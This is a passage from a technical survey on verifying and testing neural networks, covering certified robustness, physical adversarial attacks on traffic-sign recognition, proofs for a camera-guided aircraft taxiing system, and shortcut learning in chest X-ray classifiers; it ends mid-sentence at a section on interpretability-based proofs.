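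The certified figure dates from 2020, and RobustBench does not track certified methods systematically. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 at the same distance, about 33 points below the best accuracy under attack. The network's design guarantees that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can overturn the answer.

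### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyse a method that works for networks of any size because it never examines the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network f, and returns the most common answer. In the ideal case of unlimited copies, the smoothed classifier is

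g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ for each pixel value. If the most common class has a probability p above one half, g returns that class for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

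The formula comes from the worst case. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning class loses the most probability if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. With p = 0.99, that boundary lies 2.33σ from the original image. After the image moves a distance d, the class has probability Φ(2.33 − d/σ). This is about 0.63 at d = 1 and falls to 0.5 at d = 1.16, where another class could win. No other boundary shape is worse, so the guarantee holds for any network f.

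The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. An engineer has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies and allow for sampling error. Suppose f gives the same answer for 990 of 1,000 copies. The best estimate of p is 0.99, but an engineer who accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of overestimating p can use a value of at most about 0.976, which reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to 0.99. Even if all 1,000 copies give the same answer, the radius is only 1.23, and with 100,000 matching answers it is only 1.91. At a 0.1 per cent risk per image, an engineer who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten invalid certificates, whereas a sound verifier that works on the weights gives none.

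A smoothing certificate, like other proofs of local robustness, does not show that the network's answer is right. For example, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses smoothing to certify whole regions in which a network gives the same wrong class.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, when no other certified method worked on ImageNet. Within that distance, an attacker could change one pixel value by 127 brightness levels, or all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by a third of a level each. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows every value to change by up to four levels, or a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. The 49 per cent covers a far smaller change than the 62.12 per cent under attack, so the two cannot be compared directly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes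 versions of the method that use other kinds of noise and can certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others.

### Stickers on road signs

Critics object that small pixel changes are the wrong threat. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign rarely has access to the camera's output but can easily put a sticker on the sign. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. If it covers 5 per cent of a 32-by-32 colour image, it changes about 154 pixel values and can move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 12, about ten times the radius in the smoothing example. None of the certificates above would cover a change that large. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance differently.

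The small-distance test is still useful because a network that fails it would also fail any broader requirement that includes tiny changes. It is also precise enough to refute false claims, which is how researchers exposed many weak defences. A test with stickers is less precise, because people can disagree about how much of a sign a sticker may cover before the sign itself is defective.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern designed to fool a classifier from many distances and angles. The classifier mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

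Lu, Sibai and colleagues responded to an early version of that work in *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017). They pointed out that the classifier had received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene. Two standard object detectors still recognised the altered signs. Song, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then designed patterns to fool detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they reported that one detector missed the stop sign in over 85 per cent of frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5 per cent when it carried stickers.

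These experiments used research models, and results on commercial systems are mixed. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign caused the camera system in two 2016 Teslas to read 85. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success rates were much lower than the original papers suggested.

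Many commercial systems remember a traffic sign once they have recognised it, which probably makes hiding a sign harder because the attack has to work continuously while the car approaches. If an attack succeeded independently in 84.8 per cent of frames, it would hide the sign for 20 frames in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Successive frames resemble one another, so the true figure could be much higher. An attack that creates a false sign may need to succeed in only a few frames. A safety case for a car needs the probability that the system misses or misreads a sign over a whole approach, which cannot be determined from accuracy on single images.

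## Camera-guided taxiing under changing light and weather

Rain, dusk or a bumped camera can make a vision network fail without any attacker. Borg and colleagues class such failures under a broad sense of robustness. TaxiNet, a well-studied vision network, estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images so that a controller can steer along the centre line. Boeing built an experimental taxiing system around such a network, and researchers have trained several versions on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11.

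Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trained one version of the network on 40,000 images of clear mornings. They then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in every run.

### From image to steering angle

Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centre line in metres, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway in degrees, θ. The version of TaxiNet that researchers usually verify takes a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels and returns the estimates p̂ and θ̂. A simple rule then sets the steering angle, also in degrees:

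φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

The aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels. Its distance p from the centre line therefore changes at 5 sin θ metres per second, where θ is its heading, and its heading changes at tan φ radians per second, where φ is the steering angle. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre line, so the main specification is that |p| never exceeds 10.

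If the network received p and θ directly, a verifier could treat the closed loop like those in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The camera makes verification difficult because the verifier needs a description of the images each state can produce.

### Why the possible images have no formula

An image of 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels each can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, for which no steering angle is correct, so a specification has to define which images the camera could really take. This would mean defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like the runway from a given position. The same position gives different images depending on the light, the skid marks and whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

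*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the same problem for a car. The set of "all images with a car five metres ahead" is easy to describe in words, but the images also depend on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Some researchers have used exact geometric models of a camera, but these work only for simple scenes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) concludes that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

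Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a known image. Researchers had already used this approach on the taxiing network and found sequences of noise that steer the aircraft off the runway. However, the approach does not cover changes as large as a shadow or a skid mark.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. (Sydney Katz, who led this work, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) Their generator G turns the state and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, into an image. The extra numbers, called latent variables, allow for different images from the same state. Joining the generator to the controller C gives one network with four inputs:

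φ = C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)).

The verifier no longer needs a description of the images. It only needs ranges for four numbers.

The team trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with p up to 11 metres and θ up to 30 degrees in either direction. The generator used layers that most verifiers could not handle, so the team trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce its outputs. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the wider range.

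The latent variables were meant to capture changes along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible, not changes in weather. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

### Which starting states were proved safe

The verifier divided the state space into 16,384 cells (128 × 128), each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, it used branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce over all permitted values of the latent variables. It then used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft might reach next. A starting cell is safe if no sequence of these steps leads off the runway.

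The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. It failed for cells near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. These failures don't prove that the cells are unsafe, because the method overestimates which cells the aircraft can reach. But some of them are certainly unsafe, even if the network's estimates are perfect. For example, an aircraft that starts 9.5 metres from the centre line, pointing 20 degrees outwards, rolls about half a metre past the edge before it straightens out, because the steering rule turns it back at only about 16 degrees per second.

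The team also proved that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. From any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, the computed set of possible states shrinks to a small region around it. The set stops changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region. This result does not imply the first, because an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres out and points 10 degrees outwards briefly crosses the edge on its way back.

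### How closely the generator matches the camera

These proofs hold for the images that the generator can make. To find out how many real images that includes, Katz and colleagues took each training image oᵢ, with state sᵢ, and calculated its distance from the nearest image the generator can make for that state:

dᵢ = min_z ‖G(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖₂.

The generator's recall is the share of images with a distance below some limit. Measuring recall revealed a faulty generator that could produce only the gaps between centre-line dashes. In the worst match for the generator used in the proofs, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

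A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from black to white, or changing all 128 pixels by about 22 brightness levels each. As the previous section showed, much smaller changes can flip a network's answer. The proof would therefore extend to a nearby real image only if a verifier also established local robustness around every generated image. The team named this combination of scene changes and noise as future work.

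A more basic limitation is that recall compares the generator with its own training images, so it can show that the generator failed to learn something in those images but not that the images omit something. If the images contain no rain, for example, the generator cannot produce rain, and this does not lower its recall.

### Tighter proofs and better generators

Cai and colleagues later reduced the excess in the computed sets. The original method calculates the range of steering angles for a whole cell and then combines the extremes, even if they belong to different states within the cell. Cai and colleagues added the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier tracks which state leads to which steering angle. They also joined copies of the network to cover several steps at once, because rounding the result up to whole cells after every step adds more excess. On the taxiing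 problem, the final region near the centre line shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with the first change and 240 with both.

They then tried a harder problem, in which a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The controller uses 32-by-32-pixel images and acts 20 times per second. The table gives results for 10,000 starting cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. The table also includes later results from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026).

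| Method | Images | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step at a time | Greyscale | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps | Greyscale | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps | Greyscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

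The zero in the first row comes from rounding up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in one step, which can be enough to take it into the next cell. The verifier then has to include that whole cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, in the set of places the car could be. After about 100 steps, this set reaches the obstacle, although the real car would have moved at most 1.5 metres. A controller that acts only five times per second is slightly worse at braking, but when the verifier analyses three of its steps at once, just 3.5 per cent of cells remain undecided.

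Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe even with perfect vision, because the car could not stop in time. With the benchmark's strongest braking, about 7.9 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. Full braking from the first moment would still fail in about 32 per cent of the state space, which is close to the 35 per cent of cells found unsafe.

Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 greyscale cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 2,208 of them safe by calculating forwards from each starting cell, and another 1,105 by also working backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. Almost all the rest needed tighter bounds and a finer division of the cells. The whole benchmark took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. For the colour images, they replaced the GAN with a generator that has one latent variable with a physical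 meaning, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers a condition an engineer can name, unlike a proof over arbitrary latent numbers. The proof lets the sun's height change at every step, so it is stricter than necessary. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells.

The colour result uses a simpler vision network than the original benchmark did. In a test with a limit of ten processor-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for the simpler network and 10 for a network of the original type and size, which uses attention layers. The larger network's distance estimates had an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the simpler one, so an engineer may have to give up accuracy to obtain a proof.

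The team also trained new generators for the taxiing problem but did not repeat the taxiing proofs with them. On 1,002 images held back from their training, the best new generator had an average pixel error (root mean square) of 0.032 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 for the generator that Katz and colleagues used. The older generator is about the same size and had been trained on those images. The comparison somewhat favours the new generators because their training directly minimised pixel differences. It also sets the latent variables to the middle of their ranges, so it measures the quality of a typical image and not how much variation the generator can produce. All the images came from simulators, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generators to a real camera.

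### Tests under other conditions

An engineer can test a network under a particular condition by collecting or creating images of that condition and counting the errors, which doesn't require a model of every possible image. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, correctly classifies about 76 per cent of the original photographs and about 39 per cent of the corrupted ones.

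Accuracy can fall even when nobody corrupts the images. Also in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it meets in use.

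Accuracy on separate images is a poor guide to how the closed loop will behave. One bad estimate hardly affects a taxiing aircraft, because the next image corrects it, but rain or a tilted camera can cause the same error in image after image. Under the steering rule above, a constant error of 7 degrees in the estimated heading makes the aircraft settle about 4 metres from the centre line.

Engineers can test for such effects by simulating whole runs. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a program to search for conditions in which Boeing's system strayed far from the centre line. In some of these, the aircraft left the runway entirely. The team traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. A search like this can find counterexamples, but only under conditions that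 the simulator can represent and the engineers choose to vary.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach is to accept that the network will sometimes fail and to detect unfamiliar images while the aircraft is moving. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a detector for a taxiing prototype based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers z₁, z₂, … and reconstructs the image from them. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so values far from zero suggest an unusual image. The detector's confidence that an image is familiar is

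conf(z) = (∏ᵢ exp(−zᵢ²/2))^(1/κ),

where κ sets the scale. The detector ran in real time and flagged unusual inputs, but an unfamiliar image can still happen to produce ordinary values of z.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports tests of a distribution shift detector on a version of TaxiNet trained on images from 8 a.m. to noon. The tests included evening runs and runs with the camera knocked askew, which made the taxiing system fail consistently. The detector gave no false alarms. However, there is no guarantee of how quickly it would detect a change, because the method places no limits on what the change might be.

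Sinha and colleagues obtained a guarantee by calibrating their detector on failures. They treat an estimate as faulty if it is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. In 100 simulated runs with varying weather, they recorded the detector's score at the moment of the first fault, if there was one. In later runs, the aircraft brakes to a stop if its current score is high enough compared with the recorded ones. With n recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the probability of missing a fault is at most

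δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where D measures how much faults in use differ from those in the calibration runs, from 0 for no difference to 1.

With 49 recorded faults and a δ of 10 per cent, the alarm sounds if the current score is higher than at least five of the recorded scores. If conditions have not changed, the score of a new fault is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so it falls in the lowest five places, and the alarm misses it, 10 per cent of the time. The formula's upper limit is 12 per cent. This reasoning holds even for a poor detector, although a poor one would cause many false alarms. Very low risks require many recorded faults. A useful monitor with a total risk of 5 per cent needs at least 20, and one with a risk of one in a million needs about a million.

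In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every risk level, and false alarms were rare even at the 5 per cent level. At the 10 per cent level, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 per cent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. Braking worked as a fallback because it does not depend on the camera. A drone that loses its vision over a busy road cannot just land, so Sinha and colleagues also designed a controller that always keeps a safe escape route available.

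### A condition nobody recorded

Suppose de-icing fluid smears the camera lens, and none of the training images, simulations or calibration runs included this. The proofs by Katz and colleagues would not apply, because their generator could not make a smeared image even if it included the height of the sun. A search in a simulator would find the problem only if an engineer had thought to model it. Good results on ImageNet-C's blurred photographs would be mildly encouraging, but would not give an error rate for taxiing with a smeared lens.

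The run-time monitor has the best chance of helping, since it can work without identifying what is wrong with the image. If the smear raises the score enough, the aircraft stops safely. But the guarantee no longer gives a useful figure, because D is unknown and could be close to 1. An engineer would have to smear a lens and record new runs to get one.

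## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues

A network fails on images from a smeared lens because they no longer resemble its training data. Networks can also do well on familiar images for the wrong reason, which makes their good test results misleading. In shortcut learning, a network learns a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data instead of the feature its designers intended. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of a network that should recognise cows but learns to recognise grass. Engineers would notice this if they could read the network's reasoning, but in practice they have to infer it from test results. Studies of chest X-rays show how badly this can go wrong.

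### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

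The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana. It was also lower on Mount Sinai's images alone (0.805) and on the NIH's alone (0.733). Much of the classifier's success on the mixed set therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart. This helped because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH's.

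A short formula gives the value of such a cue. Suppose a classifier ignores the disease and gives a high score to every image with the cue and a low score to every other image. If a is the share of diseased images that have the cue, b is the share of healthy images that have it, and ties count as half, then

AUC = (1 + a − b)/2.

The cue here is that an image was taken at Mount Sinai. About 92 per cent of the test images with pneumonia came from there, but only about 20 per cent of the rest, so ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues did this and obtained 0.861.

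The formula also explains why a held-out test cannot expose the shortcut. Engineers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so a and b are about the same in the test and training sets, and so is the AUC the cue produces. The AUC falls only where the cue is less closely tied to the disease. At a hospital where the cue is equally common among sick and healthy patients, a equals b and the AUC is 0.5.

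To test this mechanism, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
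| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance on the Indiana images did not improve. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are uncertain by about ±0.09, and the declines within that column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is well established for all four unequal sets.

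A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence.

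### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had taken nearly all their positive images from one source and nearly all their negative images from another. On such data, a network that only recognises the source has an almost perfect AUC.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks on two datasets in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. Dataset I combined 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic with 408 images from scientific publications and websites, about three quarters of them positive. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test. Its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images came from the same region of Spain, but the two groups came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

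| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost about half or more of their performance above 0.5, the score for pure guessing, when they were tested on the other dataset. Excess complexity was not the cause, since simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The team checked this because the labels in the two datasets might have meant different things. Published images tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

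In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues compared a network trained on COVIDx, a public collection, with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit. Henry Ford's positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. The COVIDx network had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Henry Ford network scored 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside datasets, so comparing only the internal scores would have favored the network that did worse on the outside datasets.

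These networks probably did little direct harm. The Allen School (2021), DeGrave and colleagues' department at the University of Washington, reports that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that nobody knew whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or non-existent.

### How the cues came to light

The drop in AUC showed that something was wrong but not what. To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which assign each pixel a number for its influence on the network's output. Their version, Expected Gradients, compares the image x with many reference images x′:

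φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here φᵢ is the importance of pixel i, f is the network's output, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets a point on the line from x′ to x. If f were linear with a weight of 2 on some pixel, and that pixel were 0.3 brighter in x than in the average reference image, its importance would be 0.6. The importances of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the references.

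The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team then trained generative networks, like those in the taxiing proofs, to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The networks altered the lungs, as they should, but frequently also added or removed markers and changed the image's edges.

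Neither method proves that a particular marker affects the diagnosis, so the team edited images by hand. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50 per cent for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995 to 98.8 per cent for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's probability more. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

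These single examples show that markers and positioning can greatly change the output, but they don't show how often this changes a diagnosis. Together with the networks' worse performance on outside data, they are strong evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts. The changes to the lungs also suggest that the networks had learned some real signs of disease.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

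A saliency map can look sensible and still reveal nothing about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and checks whether its maps still highlight the features that matter for the original task.

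Some methods failed the checks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, the plain gradient changed a great deal when the weights were randomized. With "gradient times input", which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, because the brightness values are themselves a picture of the bird even when the gradients are noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. When a digit classifier was trained on random labels, many methods produced plausible maps of a zero although the classifier was no better than guessing.

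Expected Gradients also multiplies the gradient by a difference in brightness. A pixel that the network ignores has a gradient of zero and so gets no importance, but a bright marker on a dark background can stand out even if the network is no more sensitive to it than to other parts of the image. Other researchers had questioned the reliability of saliency maps for medical images, so DeGrave and colleagues tested theirs on 100 X-rays. Replacing the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest importance changed the output more than replacing the same number at random. This supports the maps, although replacing unusually bright pixels also changes their values more. The marker exchange is better evidence because it directly measures the effect of a specific cue.

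Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, and designers of new methods still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a network designed to be easier to interpret. But even a faithful map only shows where in the image the network responds, without identifying the feature it responds to. Zhang and colleagues found that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software, can also serve as shortcuts. Both are present in the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs would look reassuring even if the network was identifying the machine.

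Zhang and colleagues check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. They divided 46,894 X-rays of healthy patients into two random halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. Because neither half contained disease, the classifier could learn only the alteration. It then separated positive from negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three outside datasets, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. The method can find only shortcuts that someone already suspects and knows how to imitate.

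### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Testing at another hospital exposes a network's reliance on a cue only if the cue is less informative there. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in images from outside hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

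Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), are a clearer example. Many X-rays of the condition in public datasets were taken after treatment. A network that detects drains will do well wherever doctors treat the condition this way, but it may miss patients who don't have a drain yet, who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

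Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 small linear classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network and measured each probe's confidence by how far its prediction was from 50 per cent. Boland and colleagues had planted artificial shortcuts in training data and found that noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a coloured square affected the later ones. In MedCLIP, confidence about collapsed lungs rose sharply in the later layers, and Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a local cue such as a drain.

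This evidence is weaker than that from the marker exchange. A collapsed lung is also confined to part of the image, so a network that properly recognised it might show the same rise. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference than in the earlier network. The drain labels were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images of patients without a collapsed lung and found a drain in three that the dataset listed as having none. On a second dataset, confidence about collapsed lungs rose in the early layers, which would fit a cue spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise. But images from one of the two scanners also have a local cue, an "R" marker in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which kind of shortcut was involved.

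Other recent work responds to the limits of saliency maps. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large numbers of maps by hand, and describes a generator that edits X-rays to expose shortcuts. The generator automates the kind of test that DeGrave and colleagues did manually, but it may introduce cues of its own. Zhang and colleagues' contrast classifier separated real X-rays from images made by RoentGen, another X-ray generator, with an AUC equivalent to 0.95. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) addresses cues that people cannot see, such as subtle traces of a patient's age, sex or race.

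### Inspection, fault tracing and prediction

Regulators increasingly expect transparency. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and US oversight of medical devices among the frameworks that emphasize transparency, robustness and fairness. How much transparency adds to a safety case depends on what engineers use it for.

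Inspecting a model means checking its reasoning before anyone uses it. Guidelines for conventional medical prediction models recommend reporting every variable and its coefficient so that a reviewer can question each one. Zech and colleagues, whose network had 6,963,081 parameters, consider this incompatible with deep learning. For the reasons above, saliency maps are a poor substitute. Reverse-engineering the network's internal algorithm would come closer to inspection.

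The X-ray studies give much better support for fault tracing, which starts from a known or suspected failure. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to identify cues the classifiers might be relying on, then confirmed them with edited images. Sometimes looking at the images is enough. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. They learned only by examining the X-rays that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, compared with 32.8 in the emergency department), so even a network built for this one hospital could have used these image differences to help predict pneumonia.

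Predicting failures is harder. A network's own confidence is an unreliable guide, since all of Pedersen and colleagues' final probes were poorly calibrated: their output probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease. An engineer who knows that a network relies on chest drains can predict that it will miss the disease in untreated patients, and can measure how often it does so on images without drains. This works only for cues that someone has thought of, and Zech and colleagues had not thought of the reversed images.

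## Proofs about a small transformer built from an explanation of it

Mechanistic interpretability goes further than saliency maps, because researchers try to reverse-engineer the weights into an algorithm a person can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation to prove how accurate a small network is. Someone who knows how a network reaches its answers can treat many inputs as one case, which shortens the proof. This is a technical reason to link transparency with state-space explosion, two challenges whose survey ratings correlated at 0.91.

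### The network and the claim

The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced to a single attention layer. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible sequences. On average, the networks give the correct output for 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

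Here the specification is easy to write and covers every input. The claim to prove is a lower bound b on accuracy:

(number of sequences t for which the network outputs max(t)) / 64⁴ ≥ b.

Unlike local robustness, this claim allows some errors. A network that gets one sequence in twenty wrong could still satisfy a lower bound of 95 per cent on accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates b from the weights, and a general argument on paper shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A compact proof is quick to check, but people may have spent months studying the network to find it. The team left rounding errors to future work.

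### How the network finds the maximum

The attention layer gives each number in the sequence a weight:

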